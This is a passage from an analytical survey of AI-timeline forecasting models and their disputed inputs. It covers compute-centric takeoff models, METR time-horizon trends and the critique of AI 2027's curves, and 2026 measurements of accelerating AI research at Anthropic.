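This example assumes that progress stays twice as fast. Economists usually expect research to become harder as the easy ideas run out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the growth rate of algorithmic quality A as

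growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × F^λ,

where F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If φ is below 1, the same effort produces slower growth as algorithms improve. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, for example, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate at first, but the gain has disappeared by the time algorithms are twice as good as they would otherwise have been.

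*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) added this kind of research process to Cotra's model. In this version, spending on research rises as AGI approaches, and AI takes over a growing share of research tasks before it can do all of them. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. If the compute required for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap brings AGI sooner, because useful AI research assistants arrive earlier.

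Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Davidson set the requirement at 10³⁶ operations, about 30 times Cotra's middle anchor, and this alone would have made the date later. The added research process therefore probably made the date more than ten years earlier.

Later updates to the values made a similar difference. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, Crox (2025) reran Davidson's model with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and with a lower requirement.

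| Growth | Requirement, in operations | Date of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10³⁶ | About 2040 |
| Updated | 10³⁶ | Late 2034 |
| Original | 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| Updated | 2 × 10³² | Late 2028 |

Here the requirement mattered more than the growth rate, because the requirement fell by almost four orders of magnitude and Crox entered the new growth rates cautiously. The feedback in Davidson's model also speeds up growth in the later years whatever the starting rate, so a higher starting rate brings the arrival date forward by fewer years.

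Crox based the lower requirement on the abilities of AI systems rather than on the brain. He estimated that systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, then used Davidson's gap between partial and full automation to calculate how much more effective compute they needed. Because this is a different method of estimating the requirement, part of the eight-year change could count as structural.

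Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the feedback to the whole economy. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth. The model calculates investment instead of taking it as an input, so automation can affect how much money is available for further AI development. It also makes rapid expansion costly.

### The research loop of the AI Futures Model

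With its median inputs, GATE puts AGI in 2034, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released its own model in December 2025. That model sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by extending the trend in METR's time horizons rather than by comparing AI with the brain.

In the model's research loop, better coding AI lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company also needs computing power to run them. How much it learns from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and interpreting results. The company uses what it learns to make its software more efficient, though each further gain is harder to find. More efficient software and more computing power for training together raise effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and research taste,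 and the loop repeats.

The AI Futures Project's previous model predicted a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the shape of the time-horizon trend. With median values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, three to five years later. The table breaks down the five-year difference.

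| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Computing for experiments added as a factor | 1 year |

The two years in the second row have several causes. The old model wrongly assumed that software gains never get harder to find, so a twofold uplift would have doubled the pace of progress forever. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the milestone. About half of that overestimate came from a programming error and half from an optimistic way of estimating values between the present and the milestone.

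New values for existing factors therefore account for about two of the five years, and a missing factor for one. The remaining two years come from a combination of a missing effect, wrong values and a bug. AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its forecast more than new evidence did, which supports the claim that structure matters more. But structure accounts for between one and three years of the delay, depending on how the remaining two years are classified.

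The new model gave a median arrival date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, a factor the model does not treat separately. He also moved the 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are a discrepancy term chosen by judgment, and they affect the late dates much more than the median.

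Once AI can do all the research, small changes in feedback strength have large effects. In the old model, each doubling of AI's research uplift takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 3.2 years in the old model and 26 in the new one. The new model's ratio is very uncertain, and the doublings still get faster in 38 percent of its simulations. In the full model, growth in computing and better coding also speed up progress.

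### Labor and compute as substitutes or complements

Adding computing for experiments to a model raises the question of how it combines with labor. If the two are substitutes, a company with millions of AI researchers can make up for limited computing by designing better experiments. If they are complements, the researchers will end up waiting for computers. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labor L in the formula

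F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. At exactly 1, the formula becomes an ordinary product, K^γ × L^(1 − γ), like those in a Fermi estimate. The table assumes equal weights and a fixed amount of compute.

| σ | Research effort after labor grows 1,000-fold | Research effort with unlimited labor |
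|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 32 times | Unlimited |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | No change | No change |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. The companies bought much more computing per employee, and the basic version of the calculation gives σ = 2.58.

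But frontier models also grew during this period, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. In the other version, Whitfill and Wu count the near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of its raw computing power. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ falls from above 1 to below 1, which is the important change. The formula does not allow negative values, but the new estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

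Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to algorithmic quality, so algorithmic progress can keep accelerating without new hardware if φ + λ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this possible, although the evidence is mixed. If σ is below 1, effort reaches a ceiling, and acceleration requires φ to be above 1. Progress would then speed up even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

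The choice of what to count therefore determines whether runaway progress from software alone looks plausible. This is a strong case that structure matters, but the data behind it are weak. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

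Even if labor and compute are complements, AI could greatly speed up research before compute becomes the limit. With σ = 0.9, the ceiling in the table is 512 times the original effort. Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone depend on the speedup over the next few years, while Whitfill and Wu's conditions concern whether growth can accelerate without limit.

Other models of feedback differ in which limits they include. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies how AI labor replaces human labor and deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five possible bottlenecks: human labor, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI. A shortage of any one could weaken the feedback, so a model that leaves one out may overstate the feedback.

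### Adoption and the choice of milestone

All these models mainly forecast what AI will be able to do, but businesses and governments may take much longer to use those capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than its capabilities do.

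Davidson estimated that it might take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He estimated that AI's actual use might take about ten years to grow from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, if the AI does what people intend. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an extra seven years for adoption delays the arrival date as much as a ten-million-fold increase in the compute required.

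Whether a forecast should include the years adoption takes depends on its milestone. Karnofsky defines transformative AI as causing a transition comparable to the industrial revolution, so his estimate should include adoption. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a model capable of causing such a transition, which leaves adoption out. The Automated Coder milestone only requires AI to be useful inside one AI company. Davidson expects AI companies to adopt AI for their own research almost as fast as its capabilities improve, because they know the work well and face less regulation.

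The tasks left to people can also limit AI's effects. If AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and the rest takes people as long as before, the whole job goes at most ten times faster. Davidson used to give this argument more weight, but came to think that AI able to do 90 percent of cognitive tasks would attract so much investment, and speed up AI research so much, that the remaining tasks would soon be automated too.

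Some risks from AI could arise before it is widely adopted. Davidson gave a 15 percent chance that AI able to disempower humanity would exist before AI added $3 trillion a year to the economy, equivalent to automating about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. An accurate forecast of when AI will transform the economy could therefore give too late a date for the danger.

Forecasters can also measure adoption directly by using revenue in the threshold formula. The AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, reaching that level would take about twelve years instead of six.

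## The shape of the trend in AI time horizons

The dates in the AI Futures Model depend on the trend in METR's time horizons. An AI with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI itself usually finishes much sooner. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and forecasters soon disagreed about how to extrapolate the trend.

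### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tests include about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a second to about 30 hours. Professionals attempt them against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR uses an expert's estimate instead for 29 percent of the tasks.

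Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The length at which the AI succeeds 80 percent of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon about 70 minutes.

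A model completes about half of the tasks at its time horizon on average, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

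### Two ways to extend the trend

A forecast needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target, which is the horizon at which the forecaster thinks AI will reach the milestone. If the doubling time stays constant, growth is exponential and

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon).

Suppose the horizon is 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months. Ten years of full-time work, or about 20,000 hours, is 80,000 times longer, so reaching it would take 16.3 doublings, or 6.1 years.

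Now suppose that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.6, and the time needed for n of them is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The horizon reaches ten years after 37 months instead of 73. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. In general, if the first doubling takes T and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction α, the horizon becomes infinite after T/α.

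### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project used both curves to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, in the timelines model it released with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model started from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a typical doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months. Eli Lifland set the target horizon at ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. Both forecasters gave the exponential curve and the 10 percent curve 45 percent of the weight each, and left 10 percent for slower growth. The model then moved the dates earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research, so even its "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

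In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the choice of curve largely determined the result. The date at which the curve reaches infinity, T/α, depends on neither the starting horizon nor the target. A Reddit user had tested this by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

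Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings. These delay a ten-year horizon by more than 13 years if growth is exponential, but by only eight months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The choice of target also matters less in the second case. Lifland's target comes 28 months after Jurkovic's on the exponential curve, but only eight months after it on the other.

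Despite α's importance, every simulation run that used the faster curve set it to exactly 10 percent. The simulation also fixed the starting horizon, but that matters much less.

METR had published only 11 data points, too few to determine the shape of the trend. The critique fits two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both match the data closely. On one curve the time horizon becomes infinite by 2030, while on the other it is still a few months. The critique also draws six curves that someone could defend with a plausible argument about which data to trust. The table gives the dates when these six curves reach the two forecasters' targets.

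| Story | A month and a half | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, including faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Recent fast growth continues at a constant rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth gradually speeds up, without reaching infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

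These stories are not equally likely, and titotal endorses none of them. The third and fifth are both exponential and differ only in the value they use for the doubling time. That difference alone shifts the date for reaching the ten-year target by about six years.

### What the forecasters changed and what they defended

The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important was a bug in how the model estimated AI's effect on the speed of research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the model estimated that research would go 3.1 times faster than without AI, instead of the 1.9 times Lifland intended. Extended back to 2022, the faulty formula implied that AI had slowed research. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median by nine months, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.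 Corrections from titotal and another critic, plus a few of the group's own, together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

AI Futures Project agreed that the forecast is mathematically insensitive to the starting horizon, but disagreed with testing this by changing only the starting horizon. If doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should have a longer doubling time, so lowering the starting horizon should move the whole curve to the right. For example, if the horizon were 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the next doubling would take 5 months, and every later date, including the date when the horizon becomes infinite, would be 5 months later. If only the starting horizon changed, the ten-year horizon would arrive less than a month later, and the date when the horizon becomes infinite would stay the same.

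The right correction depends on why the starting horizon is lower. If AI is less capable than the forecaster thought, moving the curve makes sense. But if METR's tests had made every horizon look twice as long as it was, the observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months, and only the starting value should change.

The group also defended faster-than-exponential growth, and said it should have given this more than 45 percent of the weight. One argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. The horizon would be infinite because a task's length is defined by how long it takes a person, so the AI would not have to solve problems of unlimited difficulty. The argument does not establish when the speedup begins,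 and growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before such an AI is built.

The other argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. Long tasks use these skills repeatedly, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once. The critique's earlier objection was that AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither side had measurements of tasks anywhere near 1,000 years long.

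Lifland tried to estimate the effect without first working out what his answers would imply for the curve. When he compared tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks, his answers implied that each doubling takes about 0.93 times as much effective compute as the one before. Comparing weeks with years gave a ratio of 0.7. No single ratio fits both estimates, but the group found no better curve that was as simple, so it kept the formula. For its next model, it chose a median ratio of 0.92, this time with a range.

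### One number or a different curve?

The next dispute was about that ratio, known in the AI Futures Model as the doubling difficulty growth factor. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the time horizon measure, found that changing the ratio could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the ratio.

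The table shows how the ratio affects the result of the simple calculation when the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The calculation leaves out AI's help with research.

| Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Years to a month and a half | Years to ten years | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.92 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
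| 0.95 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 1 (exponential) | 3.7 | 6.1 | Never |
| 1.05 | 4.7 | 9.1 | Never |

For both finite targets, the date changes smoothly as the ratio passes 1. The exponential is one member of a family of curves, so within that family the dispute is about the value of the ratio. Extending a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart sets the ratio to exactly 1, just as leaving a factor out of a product sets that factor to 1. Letting the ratio range from 0.9 to 1.05 makes the ten-year date uncertain by six years.

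The choice of family is structural. A constant ratio implies an infinite time horizon at a finite date whenever the ratio is below 1, and it cannot represent growth that stays exponential for years and then speeds up, or Lifland's own pair of estimates. Kwa's 21-year range comes from changing one number within a single structure. It is therefore better evidence that values can matter than that structure does, although the number has such a large effect only because of the formula it is in.

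Kwa's own model doesn't use time horizons. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and directly estimates how the share of AI research that AI can automate rises with effective compute. Its median date for 99 percent automation is 2032. This approach removes the ratio but requires a guess about how quickly better AI leads to more automation, and that guess is one of the two that affect the date most.

### How much the measurement itself can move

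Forecasts also depend on how METR turns test results into a horizon. In March 2026 METR tried about a dozen ways to fit the success curve, including using a common slope for every AI, allowing for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and taking simple rolling averages. For Claude Opus 4.6, horizon estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent success and about 2 at 80 percent. The choice of method made less difference for most earlier models.

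The usual curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them make the whole curve shallower. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled. The method that gave all models the same slope was the most accurate on tasks left out of the fitting.

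The choice of tasks often mattered more, changing the estimated horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction. For example, using only the private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public tasks about optimizing AI systems. The human times are another weak point, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

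Most of these errors barely affect an arrival date. With a doubling time of four months, a horizon that is too high by a factor of 1.5 makes the forecast about two months too early, and a factor of 2 makes it four months too early. The kind of task has a larger effect. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, a difference of about two years of progress at the same rate.

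Errors that change with task length are more serious because they can change the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily on either side of that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

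This matters for the disputed ratio because, if doublings get easier at long horizons, difficulty must level off again beyond the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian think difficulty could level off there, but could also rise steeply. The longest tasks in this data take 30 hours. Jurkovic's target is 8 times longer, and Lifland's is almost 700 times longer.

### Measurements from late 2026

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20 it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

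The longer horizon applies mainly to work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who thinks replacing AI researchers requires this kind of judgment needs a different trend, or a much longer target horizon on this one.

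The doubling time looks reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and counted people's failed attempts. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the true doubling time would be different.

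Even a reliable doubling time does not determine the shape of the trend. On the 10 percent curve, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.5 months in April 2025 to 2.6 months in November 2026, averaging about 3.6. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced the same total growth over that period. But from a horizon of 40 hours, the exponential reaches ten years in mid-2029, while the 10 percent curve reaches it in early 2028.

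This 16-month gap can now be compared with the effect of the values. In April 2025 the doubling time was the largest uncertainty, because its range of 2.5 to 9 months put an exponential's ten-year date anywhere from 3.4 to 12.2 years away. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10 percent error changes the date by only about three months, so the shape of the curve matters more. But the choice between Jurkovic's target and Lifland's still changes the exponential's date by 23 months. The shape has overtaken one of the values and not the other. (These calculations treat both targets as 50 percent horizons. For 80 percent success, the dates would be later.)

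### Letting held-out data choose the curve

Forecasters can test a curve by fitting it to early data and checking its predictions against later data. METR's original comparison covered models released up to March 2025. It favored an exponential over both a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a larger test with eight curves and four measures of ability: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's general capabilities index, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted each curve to the data available at an early date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one data point and repeated this. Because the errors were measured on later data, a curve with many adjustable numbers got no advantage from matching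 the earlier data too closely.

For every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which companies began releasing in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On METR's measure, a straight line means exponential growth, so this result favors a switch to a faster exponential over continuous acceleration. For WeirdML, a single straight line did best, perhaps because models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools.

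Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate from the test, because several accelerating curves did almost as well on each individual measure. Its longest predictions covered 12 months, while a forecast of transformative AI may extend the curve for years. Over the first three doublings, the exponential and the 10 percent curve in the *AI 2027* model differ by only about six weeks, which is less than the error from misjudging a single horizon by a factor of 1.5. The three measures that sped up also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI on automatically checked answers.

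A test like this can only compare the curves included in it. None of the eight had the exact form used in the *AI 2027* model. The winning pair of lines also needed a date for the break, which was obvious only after reasoning models appeared. Someone running the same test in early 2024 would have had no reason to include that pair, and whichever curve won would have missed the acceleration that followed.

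## Forecasts from several models compared with events in 2026

A forecasting model with far fewer factors than another can give much the same date. Kwa's 8-parameter model, which METR published in February 2026, gives a median date of 2032 for AI to automate 99 percent of AI research. The AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Automating nearly all research is harder than automating coding, so the two dates are roughly consistent.

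### A model with 8 parameters

Kwa's model has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI algorithms, C is computing power, L is human research labor, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much human labor when AI can do half of the tasks, and a hundred times as much when AI can do 99 percent. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labor and computing power speed up research, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find.

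The equation for f calculates automation from effective compute, C × S. AI can do half of the tasks when effective compute equals E, and 73 percent when it reaches E × e^(1/v). Kwa lets 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2, so the factor e^(1/v) ranges from 4.5 to 67.

That range can change the forecast by more than five years. Suppose AI could do a third of research tasks in January 2026, within Kwa's range of a quarter to a half. Reaching 99 percent would then take 3.4 to 9.6 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. If Kwa's starting rates stayed constant, with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improving 5-fold, the wait would be 3.1 to 8.7 years.

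Kwa also finds in a sensitivity analysis that v and β affect the date most. The median moves to 2034 if β is 0.9, and reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. The relative importance of labor and computing has little effect, because both grow quickly in the model. From these results and other variations, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

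The agreement with the AI Futures Model is weaker evidence than it looks, because differences between the two models can cancel out. Some of Kwa's simplifications make the date later, such as assuming that AI never automates the last few tasks and leaving out research taste. Another makes it earlier, because Kwa multiplies labor and computing, so a shortage of one never stops progress completely.

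The models also share inputs. Kwa describes the values as educated guesses from other forecasting models and from asking around, and the growth of computing after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Model's figures. The comparison suggests that most of the 33 parameters matter little if these inputs are right, but it cannot show that they are. Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but AI automated too little research then for a test to be useful.

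### Three ways to set the same threshold

The AI Futures Project changed its model's parameter values and structure at different times in 2026, which makes the effects of the two changes easier to compare. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead kept the model's structure but moved their dates about a year and a half earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also reduced the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one.

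Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether it would even be finite. In August the group therefore changed the structure of the model, adding two other ways to set the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. One uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters guess how much revenue the developer will have when it builds an Automated Coder, then calculate the capability level at which revenue would reach that amount.

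The other new method, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI help. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method extends the trend in uplift minus 1. A simplified version has only three parameters:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Measured from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

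Different evidence about uplift gives quite different dates. Anthropic employees who answered an internal survey estimated their uplift at 4 on average, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Only one value changes at a time in the table.

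| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The date moves by more than two and a half years depending on which estimate of current uplift the forecaster uses. Yet when each forecaster chose values for all three methods, the methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the values without working out the dates they implied.

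The forecasts differed much more between forecasters than between methods. After combining the three methods and making their own adjustments, Kokotajlo had a median of November 2027, Brendan Halstead of January 2029 and Eli Lifland of January 2030. All three used the same methods, so the 26-month spread comes from their different values, weights and adjustments, which counts against the claim that structure matters more than these choices.

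But the three methods differ only in how they set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. The rest of the model, which calculates when a company will have that much, is the same for all three, so an error in the projected growth of computing, for example, would affect every date. The same people also chose the values for every method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift values.

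### A measurement inside Anthropic

None of these arrival dates has come yet, but the models also predict how fast AI research should progress in the meantime. On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of that speed at Anthropic, where its staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

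METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is mainly scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates in the table.

| Method | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
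|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the scores | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Rates that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

The choice of method changes the estimate by a factor of up to 2.6, while the confidence interval for the main method spans a factor of 1.9. This favors the claim that structure matters more. The comparison is rough, though, because the first range includes the extremes of several analyses and the second leaves out the most extreme 5 percent.

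METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI, with substantial uncertainty. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence for the share due to AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

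Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took these figures to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80 percent of a twofold speedup on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number, 2^0.8 = 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3 and 2.4 for its high figure of 3.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. In August the group had judged progress to be 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario. Now the speedup from AI appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. The three methods had agreed on when the Automated Coder would arrive, but that agreement did not indicate that the model might be badly wrong about the next three months.

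A result this unlikely can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Raising the probability that the speedup is real from 4 to 50 percent takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speedup is real as if it is not. Evidence that is only five times as likely raises it to about 17 percent. A forecaster who already distrusted the model would need weaker evidence, because they would also have less trust in its 4 percent estimate.

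### What a doubled rate implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a given speedup in overall progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work. AI researchers mainly improve algorithms, which are only one of the two factors in effective compute. If the other factor, computing, keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall rate, or 2.6 times as fast with Kwa's growth rates.

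Cotra assumes algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. Research needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and combine as a product, each has an exponent of one half, so labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, or a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the increase in labor to a factor of about 10.

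This resembles the answers in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, which were as high as 12 times. METR gave those polls little weight because people had not thought much about their answers. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the exponent for labor. If the exponent is one quarter, which is within Kwa's range, labor has to increase by the fourth power of the speedup. A speedup of 2 to 3 times would then require 16 to 81 times as much labor, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

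In this calculation, the exponent changes the answer several-fold, but a different formula would make the speedup impossible to explain by labor alone. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor only doubles research effort, so algorithms could improve at most twice as fast without more computing for experiments.

### New dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher

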